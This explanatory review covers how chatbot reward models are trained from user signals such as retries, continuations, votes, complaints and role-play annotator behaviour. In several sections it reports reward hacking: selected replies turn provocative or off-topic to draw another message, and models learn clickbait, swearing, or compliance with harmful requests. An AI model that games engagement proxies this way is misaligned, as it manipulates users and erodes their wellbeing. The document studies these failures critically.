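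Irvine and colleagues don't explain why the two measures diverged. One possibility is that the continuation label favours replies that press the user to answer. For example, one draft might have the ship's captain name the port and describe it, while another has him seize the stowaway's arm and ask who else is hiding below. The second draft almost forces the user to send another message. It might also be better storytelling, or it might rely on a trick that the user tires of by the fourth evening, but the label would be the same in both cases.

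A retry is a more direct judgment of the reply itself. Users may put up with poor replies for one evening, replacing them as they go, and then not open the app again. However, the retry rates don't fit this explanation neatly, because the model trained to avoid retries reduced them slightly less than the continuation model did.

Some of the divergence could also come from how conversation length is measured, as an average over conversations in the thirty days. If the retry model kept casual users who would otherwise have left, their short conversations would pull the average down. Conversations that grew past 100 messages would also drop out of the average. Users in that group might therefore have sent many more messages in total while the average barely moved. The paper doesn't give totals, so readers can't check this.

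The retention advantage over the plain chatbot grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of days, so it widened about as much between days 6 and 30 as between days 1 and 5. The small model trained on both labels lengthened conversations by 28% in the short test, compared with 16.8% over the month. This may be because new users respond less than the mix of new and existing users in the short tests, or because the effect fades.

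A later Chai experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) had the app choose one of three small chatbots at random for each reply, and a reward model like the one from 2023 filtered the drafts. On day 20, the mixture had higher retention and more time spent on the app than any of the three chatbots alone. Users of Vicuna, one of the three, spent about as much time on the app as users of the comparison chatbot. Fewer of them came back at first, but their numbers then fell more slowly than for any other chatbot in the test.

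Lu and colleagues nevertheless call engagement, measured as time spent, their main objective, and warn that retention may not match what is "of true interest". In the 2023 paper, the goal was retention, and conversation length was a proxy for it.

Retention is probably the better sign of satisfaction, because a single provocative reply can't easily make someone decide to come back later. But it still measures use, so someone who returns out of loneliness or habit counts the same as someone who enjoys the app, and someone who got what they needed and moved on counts as a loss. Irvine and colleagues didn't ask users whether they were glad they had spent time on the app.

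### Why star ratings taught so little

Star ratings produced the weakest reward models, even though they look like the most direct evidence of what users think. Nearly all ratings are high, with four stars given to 84.3% of rated replies, three to 10.8%, two to 3.1% and one to 1.6%. Users also rate only about 1% of replies, whereas every reply can be labelled by whether the user retried it.

A model that predicted whether a reply would get two or more stars lengthened conversations by 8.70%, and one that predicted three or more lengthened them by 9.81%. The model that predicted four stars lengthened them by only 1.24%, with a margin of error of 2.47 points, so it may have had no effect. Irvine and colleagues conclude that avoiding one- and two-star replies is more important than finding four-star ones.

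The mix of ratings among the bad examples may explain this. With the threshold at four stars, about 70% of the replies labelled bad had three stars. Some of those were probably good replies to users who seldom give full marks, but they got the same label as real failures. With the threshold at three, every bad example had one or two stars, so there were fewer of them, but each was more likely to be a poor reply.

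Bad replies also do more damage than their small share suggests. If 4.7% of all replies deserve one or two stars, the same share as among rated replies, a conversation of 11 replies has a 41% chance of containing at least one. A single reply that repeats itself or gets the captain's identity wrong can end the scene, while a slightly better reply among ten good ones may change nothing. With four drafts to choose from, a reward model that can only recognise bad replies can usually avoid them.

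### From engagement to votes

Chai released the reward models trained on the combined label under a licence that forbids commercial use. The first was Chai Research's *gpt2_base_retry_and_continue_12m_reward_model* (2023). Chai then invited competition entrants to build chatbots. In a 2023 announcement, it offered them a large dataset and its own reward model, and asked them to start from a language model with 3 billion parameters.

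The competition grew into a platform with a $1 million prize. Chai Research's *Chaiverse* describes how developers submit a chatbot, Chai hosts it, and users who enter an "arena mode" rate its replies. Developers can see their ranking, download the feedback and try again. They can also submit reward models.

Chai ranks chatbots by votes between two replies, using Elo scores, a system from chess that works like the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale. On the standard scale, a chatbot 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of their comparisons. Chai's founder, William Beauchamp, said in a January 2025 Latent Space podcast, *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chat + AI with >1.4m DAU*, that about 5,000 replies are enough to rank a chatbot, so a result that used to take thirty days now takes roughly three hours. The company was testing between 20 and 50 chatbots a day.

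Votes avoid several faults of the 2023 labels. Users compare two replies directly, so neither reply is penalised when a user stops chatting because their train arrives or they reach a daily message limit. But a vote is still a quick judgement used as a proxy for a long-term outcome, and conversation length had already failed as one. A captain who swears may win a vote on one reply but become tiresome over a month. Beauchamp used swearing as an example of how votes can mislead. He said he could make any language model "20% funnier" by training it to swear, and asked whether such gains are real improvements or superficial ones.

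Chai says that votes and retention rise together. A June 2025 press release, WFMJ's *CHAI AI the research lab has now trained a social LLM*, credits training on user preferences with both higher Elo scores and better day-30 retention. An experiment that randomly assigned new users to high- and low-Elo chatbots for a month, like the one in 2023, would test that claim better.

The prize money seems to have mattered less to developers than the feedback. Chai had paid them over $100,000 by the time of the podcast, and Beauchamp said the money let them rent better hardware but didn't change how often they submitted chatbots. Chai Research's *Crowdsourcing AGI* likewise names good feedback, recognition and the satisfaction of building something popular as developers' main motivations.

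The app kept using a reward model to choose replies. Beauchamp said it now drafted sixteen replies to each message and showed only the best. Chai's replies appear all at once, not word by word, because the reward model can only score a complete reply. He described a simple version of the reward model that predicts whether the user will respond. This is the continuation label with K set to 1, which is similar to the label that did worst on retention in 2023. He presented this version as a starting point, so the model in use may well have been more elaborate.

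Chai also asked users whether conversations were appropriate, and trained a small GPT-2, the *CHAI Alignment Reward Model*, on over 150,000 of their ratings. Its predictions match users' ratings 70% of the time. The documentation gives 0.672 as the baseline score, which is probably the share of conversations that users called appropriate. If so, a model that labeled every conversation appropriate would be right 67% of the time, and training added only about three percentage points.

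In the documentation's example of an appropriate conversation, a menacing older student who is supposed to be tutoring the user orders her to thank him and do exactly as he says. The model estimates an 82% probability that users would find this appropriate. That may be a fair prediction of what role-players accept in fiction, but it isn't evidence that the conversation is good for them.

### Training the chatbot itself

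Irvine and colleagues did not retrain the chatbot in the 2023 study. They saw best-of-4 as a first step towards reinforcement learning, and hoped eventually to alternate between retraining the chatbot and retraining the reward model, each using the latest results from the other.

Chai later trained chatbots directly on users' votes. *Naive Preference Feedback DPO ELO Performance* describes an experiment with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot to make preferred replies more likely and rejected ones less likely, without a separate reward model. The experimenters collected about 120,000 user preferences involving one chatbot and trained copies of it on between 30,000 and 120,000 of them. Elo scores rose with the amount of data. Compressing the chatbot's weights to four bits each during training, which saves memory, made the results worse.

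The votes used for training and the votes behind the Elo score measure the same thing, so a rising score shows that the chatbot learned what voters like. If voters like swearing, a chatbot that swears more will get a higher score. Over-optimisation could be detected only with a measure that doesn't depend on these votes, such as retention or users' later opinion of the app.

Chai Research later used reinforcement learning on a much larger scale. On GitHub, it lists code for its internal reward models and for training with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. By November 2026, its *AI Post Training* had reported continuous improvement from sustained reinforcement learning on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, after a tenfold increase in computing power. The three algorithms it names, GRPO, GSPO and DAPO, all generate several replies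 to the same prompt and train the model towards those that score above the group's average.

The thirty-day results don't apply to reinforcement learning. Best-of-4 could choose only among replies that the chatbot would have written anyway, so the worst a badly mistaken reward model could do was pick the poorest of four ordinary replies. Reinforcement learning can teach a chatbot to write replies it would almost never have written before, and the reward model's mistakes then affect everything the chatbot writes.

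## Learning from what the user says next: BlenderBot and WildChat

Chai's continuation label is the same for a user who answers the captain with three eager sentences and one who types "ok", though only the first seems to be enjoying the chat.

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) tried to use that difference in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*. Their data came from the public logs of BlenderBot, a Meta chatbot for casual conversation. The logs hold 3.1 million chatbot replies and 3.1 million user messages from August 2022 to January 2023.

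### Choosing BlenderBot's replies

The researchers labelled each logged reply by the message that followed it, and tried several rules:

- Under the "replied" rule, a reply gets label 1 if the user wrote anything at all. This is Chai's continuation label with K set to 1.
- Under the length rule, it gets a 1 if the user's message had at least 20 words. A second version required only five.
- Under the sentiment rule, it gets a 1 if the message had at least five words and a program trained on tweets classified it as positive. A looser version also accepted neutral messages.
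- Under the joy rule, it gets a 1 if the message had at least five words and an emotion classifier called it joyful.

For each rule, they trained a separate classifier to predict the label from the conversation and the reply alone, because a new reply has no next message yet. They then used each classifier to pick the highest-scoring of 20 BlenderBot drafts (best-of-N).

The classifiers were only 60% to 76% accurate on test sets with equal numbers of 1s and 0s, where guessing gives 50%. The 20-word classifier did best. Pang and colleagues dropped three other signals because no classifier could predict them well. One was whether the user would send at least two more messages (or three, five or ten), for which accuracy stayed below 60%. Chai used that kind of label with about four times as much data and got much longer conversations, so low accuracy may not have been a good reason to drop it.

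Paid workers then compared each selected reply with BlenderBot's ordinary reply to the same conversation. Five workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. With the 20-word signal, the selected reply won 43% of comparisons and lost 31%, a lead of 12 percentage points. The table gives this lead for each signal, along with how often the selected replies showed certain behaviours.

| Signal | Lead (points) | Seeks information | Off-topic and seeks information | Controversial | Unfriendly |
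|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary replies) | – | 32.5% | 3.0% | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Replied | −1.0 | 47.5% | 5.0% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| 20 words or more | +12.0 | 46.0% | 4.5% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| 5 words or more | +5.0 | 56.0% | 8.0% | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| Positive or neutral, 5 words | +8.5 | 60.0% | 8.0% | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| Positive, 5 words | +6.5 | 41.0% | 3.5% | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| Joy, 5 words | +9.5 | 49.0% | 8.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

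The 12-point lead is based on 200 comparisons, and its margin of error is about 12 points either way, by a rough calculation from the published shares. The signal probably helped, but the order of the signals in the table is uncertain. Some of the lead may come simply from choosing among 20 drafts. Picking the draft to which BlenderBot assigned the highest probability gave a 3-point lead, and in a direct comparison the 20-word signal beat this simpler method by 37% to 29.5%.

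The workers were also judging other people's conversations, and were instructed to look for sensible, engaging and friendly replies. No live user saw the selected replies, so there is no evidence that those replies would have drawn longer or happier messages.

### What each signal encouraged

The language model GPT-3.5 classified 200 replies per signal for the behaviour columns. Its classifications matched the researchers' own more than 90% of the time.

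The "replied" signal produced the most controversial replies and did not improve the ratings. Pang and colleagues suggest that a provocative reply goads the user into answering again. This fits the suspicion from Chai's thirty-day test that a continuation label favours replies that press the user to respond. The label also provides little information for training. The classifier gave BlenderBot's ordinary replies an average score of 0.957 out of 1, so it predicted that users would answer nearly anything.

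The researchers say that the length signals, like "replied", encourage controversy and unfriendliness, but the evidence for length is weaker. The 20-word signal did not change the share of controversial replies. Unfriendly replies rose from 18 to 25 in 200, which could easily be chance. The signal still calls for caution, because a user's long message may be a tirade against the chatbot.

Combining joy with length halved the share of controversial replies, from 17% (34 replies) to 8.5% (17 replies), a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. However, Pang and colleagues warn that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious matters, such as a user's anger at an injustice or an account of a bad day. For example, if a user writes that their dog has died, the draft most likely to get a joyful answer may be one that changes the subject.

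Every signal made the chatbot ask for information more often, and three of them raised the share of off-topic questions from 3% to 8%. All three required the user's next message to have at least five words, which the chatbot can easily get by asking a simple question about something else. The joy signal is one of the three, so a signal that removes one bad habit can still introduce another.

The researchers also recalculated the ratings after removing the selected replies that were off-topic, controversial, unfriendly or insincere. The lead grew from 12 to about 16 points for the 20-word signal and from 9.5 to about 17 for joy. These larger leads somewhat overstate the method's advantage, because the researchers did not screen the ordinary replies used for comparison. But they suggest combining a user signal with a separate check for bad behaviour.

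### Reading complaints in WildChat

WildChat is a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's GPT models, recorded through a chatbot that was free to anyone willing to share their logs. Its users mostly wanted help with tasks, whereas BlenderBot's users were making small talk. When a reply falls short, WildChat users often say what was wrong with it, for example that they asked for Python and got C++.

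Peng and colleagues built their reward model, WildReward, from such messages. After removing unsuitable conversations, like those needing images or web searches, they had an open language model, gpt-oss-120b, classify a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages. About 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. People tend to move on without comment when they get what they wanted, and in a hand check, 86% of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous reply.

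Estimates of how common feedback is depend on how it is defined. Liu and colleagues annotated conversations from WildChat and from LMSYS, another public collection, and found feedback in more than half of users' later messages. They counted a rephrased request or a request for missing detail as negative feedback, whereas Peng and colleagues required explicit evidence of satisfaction or dissatisfaction. The looser definition gives more data but also wrongly labels more messages as negative, since a user may ask for more detail out of interest in the answer.

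To build the training set, Peng and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to sort the follow-up messages into five levels: rejection, correction of an error, neutral or unclear, positive engagement, and clear satisfaction. They then changed some of the labels in two further steps.

The first step recovered more positive examples. If a neutral message came within two turns of a positive one and had a similar meaning, the researchers relabelled it as positive. This added about 12,310 examples and enlarged the positive group by 29%. They checked the idea on only 20 cases, and 90% supported it. The second step dealt with complaints about refusals. They then discarded all examples still labelled neutral, which left about 186,000.

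Some of these labels reflect gpt-oss-120b's judgement rather than the user's. The labelling instructions let the model judge the reply itself when the user's message is unclear, marking a good reply as positive engagement and a poor one as a rejection. The paper doesn't report how often this happened, but the totals suggest it was common. Positive messages were about one in eighteen of the non-neutral messages in the first sample, where the instructions didn't allow such judgements. They make up nearly 30% of the final dataset, and the 12,310 relabelled examples account for less than a quarter of these positive messages. WildReward may therefore have learned partly from a language model's judgements of replies.

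### Training on four levels

With the neutral group gone, the remaining levels run from 1 (rejection) to 4 (clear satisfaction). WildReward estimates three probabilities for each reply: p₁ that its level is above 1, p₂ that it is above 2, and p₃ that it is above 3. The loss adds up three copies of the binary cross-entropy used for hearts and retries:

loss = −Σ [ s_k · ln p_k + (1 − s_k) · ln(1 − p_k) ] for k = 1, 2, 3, and score = 1 + p₁ + p₂ + p₃

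Here s_k is 1 if the reply's true level is above k and 0 otherwise. The score is the average level under the model's predicted probabilities.

Suppose the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, which gives a score of 2.6. If the user's next message showed positive engagement (level 3), the loss is −ln 0.9 − ln 0.6 − ln 0.9, or 0.72. If the user rejected the reply (level 1), the loss is −ln 0.1 − ln 0.4 − ln 0.9, or 3.32. A rejection produces a larger loss than a correction would, because it contradicts two of the model's estimates instead of one. Training on a yes-or-no label would remove this difference.

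Pang's binary classifiers for BlenderBot ranked 20 drafts well enough for people to prefer some of the results, so Peng and colleagues overstate the case when they argue that such a classifier fails to capture rankings and can't serve as a reward model. WildReward's four levels carry more information than two, but its data are still unpaired, so it too can reduce its loss by learning which conversations tend to go badly.

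### Complaints about correct refusals

Some complaints are evidence that the chatbot did the right thing, such as when a user objects because it refused a dangerous request. If training treats that objection as a sign of a bad reply, the reward model learns that refusing was a mistake.

Peng and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to re-examine the replies that users had rejected or corrected. The model classified whether each reply was a refusal and, if so, whether the request was harmful. This led them to correct about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the dataset.

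These few corrections had a disproportionately large effect. The researchers tested the smaller version of WildReward on pairs of replies to harmful requests, where the refusal is the right choice. It preferred the refusal 90.4% of the time when trained with the corrections, but only 28.5% without them. Guessing would give 50%, so the model trained without the corrections had learned to prefer compliance. Refusals are rare in these logs and tend to use the same few phrases, which may explain why so few labels were enough to teach the model a rule about them.

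The correction also lowered accuracy on harmless requests, where the helpful answer is the right choice, from 97.0% to 72.0%. The paper's discussion does not address this drop. If harmful and harmless requests mattered equally, the correction would still be worthwhile, since average accuracy rose from about 63% to 81%. But a chatbot that mostly gets harmless requests could become noticeably more reluctant to help. The safety scores are also unstable. Leaving out only the step that recovered positive examples, which is unrelated to refusals, lowered accuracy on harmful requests from 90.4% to 68.3%.

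Other evidence suggests that the dislike of refusals is widespread and shows up in other signals. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) isolated the effect of a refusal by comparing cases in WildChat and LMSYS where the same chatbot refused one prompt but answered a nearly identical one. In seven of the 13 combinations of chatbot and dataset with enough data, a refusal lowered the chance that the user wrote again by between 3 and 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect, though one had a positive estimate, which Kireyev attributes to users who kept retrying the refused request. A label based on whether the user continues the chat would therefore penalise many refusals even when nobody complains, and Meta's model of heart reactions also penalises them.

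Users may dislike an honest "I don't know" as well. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people correct answers, made-up answers and, in most groups, refusals. Participants were most satisfied with the correct answers, less with the made-up ones and least with the refusals, even though they rated the made-up answers as less accurate than the correct ones. WildReward's correction wouldn't help here, because its instructions treat any refusal of a harmless request as a mistake, even when the chatbot doesn't know the answer.

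The correction also applies only to complaints. Users sometimes praise a chatbot for going along with a request it should have refused, and Peng and colleagues describe no check on such praise.

Refusals nonetheless account for few complaints. In Liu and colleagues' samples, they made up about 2.5% of LMSYS replies and under 1% of WildChat replies, and were no more common among replies that drew complaints. The samples contained so few refusals that a moderate difference would have been hard to detect.

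### Benchmarks and policy training

WildReward's results on standard tests of reward models are uneven. The larger version, with 8 billion parameters, scored 86.0% on RewardBench, lower than seven of the eight conventional reward models compared, the best of which scored 95.1%. But it came first on a test of choosing factually correct answers from several drafts, with 65.6% against 64.4% for the next best. That fits its good result on the pairs designed to catch a preference for style over substance.

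The variety of users mattered too. When Peng and colleagues trained models on datasets of equal size, the models whose data came from ten times as many users generally did better. A company with millions of users can collect more varied data than a small team of annotators can.

WildReward also separated liked from disliked replies across different conversations better than the conventional models did. This result is less informative, because the 948 test examples came from the same kind of labelling as WildReward's training data, and the conventional models' Bradley–Terry scores aren't meant for comparing replies from different conversations.

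The more important test is whether a model improves when trained on the scores. Peng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on 20,000 prompts. For each prompt, the current version of the model wrote eight replies and WildReward scored them. The highest- and lowest-scoring replies formed a pair for direct preference optimisation, the method Chai had used with votes. The average score across six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 after training with ArmoRM, a conventional reward model.

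The largest gains, of about 8 points each, were on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where another language model judges the replies. Some of WildReward's labels probably also came from a language model, so part of the gain may reflect preferences shared by the judge and the labelling model. That can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy on school maths problems, which have definite answers, also rose from 83.6% to 87.9%. As with BlenderBot, no users tested the resulting model.

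Generating new replies during training seems to have been essential. When the researchers instead generated four replies per prompt before training and used those throughout, the average reached only 58.6. They blame distribution shift, though the smaller number of replies may also have contributed.

### When complaints made the chatbot worse

Liu and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they fine-tuned chatbots instead of training a reward model. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write better versions of replies that users had complained about, then fine-tuned two small chatbots, Vicuna and Mistral, on them. GPT-4o-mini saw the user's complaint in one version of the experiment and only the original request in the other. Both versions benefit from the stronger model, so the difference between their results shows what the complaint adds.

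Using the complaint helped on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions. With data from WildChat, Vicuna's score rose from 6.38 to 6.86 out of 10 and Mistral's from 5.77 to 6.32. With data from LMSYS, Vicuna gained less and Mistral gained nothing. On WildBench, where the average prompt is more than five times as long, using the complaint lowered scores in all four comparisons. Mistral trained on WildChat fell the most, from 51.7 to 31.8 on a different scale. Training on replies to randomly chosen requests, without regard to feedback, gave the best WildBench results.

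A complaint often contains information that the original request lacked. For example, a user might ask for a pasta recipe and then object that it should have been vegan. A rewrite that takes this into account is better for that user, but training on it with only the original request teaches the chatbot to guess at unstated wishes. Guessing might do little harm on a short, vague question, but it gets in the way on a long prompt that spells out what the user wants. Liu and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation, and one of their checks supports it. A reward model given only the original WildChat request scored the complaint-based rewrite above the fresh answer 9% of the time, compared with 44% when it was also given the complaint.

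In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) dispute the conclusion that feedback is a poor signal and argue that the automated judges are at fault. They planted errors in good answers and asked two models to improve the answers, with and without a user's explanation of what was wrong. The explanation raised the stronger model's repair rate from 86.3% to 95.6% and the weaker one's from 42.7% to 77.9%. On real complaints, the rate rose from 70% to 89% for the stronger model and from 26% to 53% for the weaker one.

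They then took the cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, and had a language model compare it with the revision made without feedback. On real conversations, the judge preferred the fixed version 34% of the time for the stronger model and 54% for the weaker one, counting ties as failures. Errors that a model can't fix without help also seem harder for it to recognise when judging. The revisions made without feedback also contained relatively more style changes, which the judge tended to reward.

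The evidence from planted errors is solid because the researchers knew the right answers. For real complaints, they used another language model to judge whether a reply had fixed the problem, and it agreed with human annotators only slightly more often than chance would predict. Judge errors can't easily explain all of Liu and colleagues' findings, because GPT-4 judged both benchmarks and scores improved on one of them. GPT-4 may be less accurate on harder questions, but nobody has tested that on the WildBench results.

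Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results also support the vegan-pasta explanation. They used a model to classify which real complaints should apply to everyone who sends the same request, and it classified only 47.9% that way. The rest may be useful for personalising a chatbot, but they would mislead a reward model that serves all users.

Selecting conversations carefully also helped in a method that uses neither a reward model nor rewritten replies. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) showed a chatbot the user's next message and measured how that changed the probability of each word in its earlier reply. They then trained the chatbot to make words less likely if seeing the message had lowered their probability. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 14.0 on hard maths and coding prompts before training, 15.5 after training on 14,000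 conversations selected for containing feedback, and 13.4 after training on 14,000 random WildChat conversations instead.

### A game in which reactions are easy to read

The clearest success with follow-up messages comes from a much narrower task. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) had people play a game with a model that processes text and images. Both players see the same ten tangrams, abstract figures made of simple shapes. The human knows which three to five are the targets and describes them, perhaps as "the bat" or "two men", and the model selects figures. They win if the model selects exactly the targets within 20 turns.

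After each round of about 330 games, the original version of the same model classified the human's reaction to each move. The researchers then fine-tuned the player on the moves that had drawn a positive reaction and deployed it again. After six rounds, the share of games won had risen from 31% to 82%. To check whether people had simply become better at describing tangrams, the researchers also deployed the original model in the last round. It won 33% of its games, which rules out that explanation.

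Learning from the game is easier than learning from WildChat because the player has one fixed goal and the rules define success. A "no" nearly always means that the model picked the wrong figure, and players have no reason to praise a wrong move. A WildChat user may be complaining about a requirement they never mentioned, or about a refusal that was correct.

In the game, if the human goes on to describe the next target without commenting on the last move, that move was probably right, and the instructions for reading reactions count this as approval. The game therefore supplies plenty of positive examples, which turned out to be the useful ones. Versions that also learned from negative reactions did worse, probably because a "no" rules out one selection and leaves many others. In WildChat, a new request might follow a good answer or a useless one, and complaints far outnumber praise.

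The game data also stayed current because each round collected reactions to the latest version of the player, including corrections of its new mistakes. WildReward, by contrast, learned from reactions to older GPT models and then had to score a different policy's replies. Chen and colleagues could also measure progress by counting wins, so they didn't need a judge whose preferences might differ from the players'.

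The drawback of this clarity is that the model learned only the game. Chen and colleagues say its abilities don't generalise beyond it and its other skills probably deteriorated.

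## Judging role-play: MiniMax's Talkie and the RoleRMBench test

A move in the tangram game is right or wrong, but a role-play prompt can have many good replies. When the stowaway asks whether he will be thrown overboard, the captain could threaten him, laugh, or hand him a mop. A good reply has to stay in character, fit what has already happened, leave room for the story to continue, and move at the pace the user wants. Readers usually agree when a captain has slipped out of character. They agree much less about pace, since some users want a slow build-up and others want the mutiny to start right away.

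This makes a retry hard to interpret. The user may have retried because the captain forgot his own ship's name, because they liked the answer and wanted another, or because they prefer a gentler captain. Only the forgotten name would make the reply worse for everyone, but Chai labels all three retries as failures.

*Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live* describes how MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the role-play apps Talkie and Xingye, deals with this. It introduces MiniMax-M2-her, a role-play model released on 23 January 2026, according to Design for Online's *MiniMax* (2026). The company is describing its own product and publishes very few figures.

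MiniMax found that users retry mostly at turning points, such as a confession of love, because they want that moment to be perfect. A reward model trained on raw retries could therefore learn to score confessions low and steer the chatbot away from the scenes users care about most.

Differences in taste cause another problem. Suppose 60% of users prefer a fast plot and 40% a slow one. Unless it is clear from the conversation which kind of user is playing, the reward model will rank the fast draft first for everyone. Tastes vary widely. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of intimate role-play and storytelling on Character.AI, reports that the platform has over 20 million active users and 18 million characters. MiniMax found that even obscure characters on its own apps keep loyal users, who leave if the model drifts towards an average personality.

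### Why A/B tests misled the company

Until mid-2024, MiniMax judged new models with A/B tests that compared how long users kept coming back to the app, how much time they spent in it and how many turns they took. A test took a week or more, and users' attachment to the old model affected the results. People who had talked to one character for months noticed when its style changed, and some complained on social media or switched back, even when the company considered the new model better.

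Suppose a new model raises retention by 3 points among new users and lowers it by 5 points among long-term users, who miss the old voice. If the test has equal numbers of each, overall retention falls by 1 point and the company drops a model that newcomers prefer. MiniMax eventually built a way to test models only on characters the user had never met. This removes the effect of attachment to a particular character, but it can't measure how well a model sustains a long relationship. Chai's thirty-day test avoided most of the problem by enrolling only new users.

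The attachment is real for at least some people. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) draws on interviews with 14 users of Xingye and similar products, some of whom had long been attached to one character across several platforms. But attachment is also a convenient explanation for a company whose users dislike its new model. Character.AI users complained in June 2024 that their bots had suddenly got worse, 404 Media reported. They might have missed a familiar voice or noticed a real decline. Comparing new users' reactions to both versions would help distinguish between these explanations.

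### Counting faults

For faster results, the company built an automated test, Role-Play Bench, on the assumption that people disagree about the best reply but can recognise a wrong one. MiniMax gives the example of a tsundere, a character type from Japanese fiction who hides affection behind hostility. If a user asks "Do you like me?", she could blush and deny it or snap at the user, but a plain "Yes, I really like you" would be out of character.

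In the test, a model plays both the character and the user for 100 turns, three times per scenario. A judge model then checks the character's lines for faults, such as confusing two people, contradicting the setting, repeating plot beats or speaking for the user. Leaving the user no opening to answer also counts as a fault, so the test, like Chai's continuation label, favours replies that invite another message.

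M2-her came first overall and fifth on storytelling. These ranks are weak evidence that users prefer the model, because MiniMax designed the test and checked the model's training data for many of the faults the test measures. MiniMax says the test correlates closely with live results but doesn't report the correlation figure.

### Learning from paid "proxy users"

MiniMax gets its training signals from a large team of paid annotators who chat inside the live product as "proxy users". It records their retries, likes, dislikes, session durations and numbers of turns. The company introduces the method, however, by describing users who keep hitting "regenerate" during a rushed action scene or linger over a poignant reply.

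Models trained directly on such signals had learned to write controversial or clickbait replies, or drifted towards a bland average. The company now cleans the data first, starting by grouping annotators by how active they are, how they play and when they chat. To see why grouping helps, suppose sessions last 40 minutes in the evening and 20 in the morning, whatever the replies are like. If 80% of the sessions with short replies happen in the evening, but only 20% of those with long replies do, sessions with short replies average 36 minutes and those with long replies average 24. Short replies seem to add 12 minutes, but the difference disappears when sessions are compared only with others from the same time of day.

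The next step separates effects that hold for annotators in general from those that depend on the group, such as a fast plot that pleases one kind of player and annoys another. In this analysis, session duration predicted satisfaction well, and the number of turns was a less reliable predictor. MiniMax doesn't explain how it measured satisfaction. The company then removes outliers, balances the sample, and discards signals attached to replies below a minimum quality, since people sometimes enjoy a reply because it is comically broken.

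The policy then trains on the cleaned signals by reinforcement learning. The company tracks how varied the policy's replies are and stops training when variety drops sharply. Training is short because role-play models often overfit by the second pass through the data. The annotators then chat with the new version, so their feedback is on replies similar to those the policy currently writes.

Paid annotators solve the attachment problem, but being paid affects how they behave. Someone paid to chat has a reason to stay in a dull session and is unlikely to come back because they miss a character. It is also unclear how much preference learning improved the model. MiniMax had already trained it on synthetic dialogues, which a reward model filtered by best-of-N and a language model rewrote, and the company publishes no comparison of the model before and after preference learning.

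### How general reward models judge role-play

Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*, built a public test from pairs of replies to the same conversation, with the same character profile, and measured reward models' pairwise accuracy on it. The table shows the average accuracy of 16 general-purpose open reward models and the accuracy of RoleRM, the researchers' own model, on each of the seven capabilities tested.

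| Capability | What the better reply does | General models | RoleRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative | Opens a story, advances it, or works in the user's ideas | 59.6% | 90.7% |
| Scene transition | Moves smoothly to another time or place | 64.2% | 90.9% |
| Role consistency | Keeps the character's identity, tone and outlook | 56.9% | 80.3% |
| Instruction following | Obeys the user, or refuses in character | 62.9% | 94.0% |
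| Safety | Avoids unsafe content without breaking the scene | 66.2% | 91.5% |
| Multi-turn coherence | Remembers and fits earlier turns | 61.3% | 82.5% |
| Attractiveness | Holds interest through expression and tension | 61.4% | 88.2% |

The best general model averaged 70.6% across the seven capabilities, and two models did worse than guessing. GPT-4o and GPT-5, used as judges, reached 69.1% and 67.6%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

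Ding and colleagues call narrative the weakest area, but the general models averaged lower on role consistency. The gap is too small to show which is weaker. The published percentages are consistent with test sets of only 50 to 71 pairs per capability, and at that size a single model's score has a margin of error of roughly 12 points. The evidence that the general models are weak overall is much stronger than the evidence about which capabilities are weakest.

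The pairs came from four existing role-play datasets. Where a dataset had no rejected replies, the researchers generated alternatives with the language model DeepSeek-V3.1. Many of the good replies came from novels and scripts, so a reward model might have recognised them by their prose. The researchers therefore had DeepSeek rephrase them in a similar style, which also cut disagreement among human judges from 14.2% to 2.8%.

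Three annotators, each with at least a master's degree in language processing, then compared the replies. They kept a pair only if one reply was better in some respect and no worse in any other, and settled disagreements by majority vote. In one batch of 1,000 candidate pairs, DeepSeek's filter kept 713 and the annotators kept 172. The annotators' rule excludes trade-offs, such as a vivid draft with a wrong detail against a dull but accurate one. A reward model choosing among live drafts encounters such trade-offs all the time, so even 70% may overstate how well the general models would do there.

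### Training on rankings

RoleRM learns from what Ding and colleagues call continuous implicit preferences. The idea is that annotators have a graded sense of how good a reply is but can't score it reliably. They therefore rank five replies to the same message from best to worst, and the researchers convert the ranking into pairs for the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The loss doesn't include how much better one reply is than another, so the model can learn degrees of quality only from many overlapping comparisons.

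The researchers tried three ways of making pairs from a ranking A > B > C > D > E:

- Neighbouring replies only (A over B, B over C and so on), which gives four pairs. Training did not settle, because adjacent replies are often nearly as good as each other.
- The best reply against every other, and every other against the worst, which gives seven pairs. Accuracy rose early and then fluctuated.
- Every possible pair, which gives ten. Accuracy rose for two passes through the data and dipped in the third.

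Removing rankings that annotators were unsure about made training steadier. Having several experts recheck only the best and worst replies improved accuracy further. The final model was built on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on about 205,000 pairs from these rankings, 50,000 examples from role-play datasets and about 106,000 general preference pairs.

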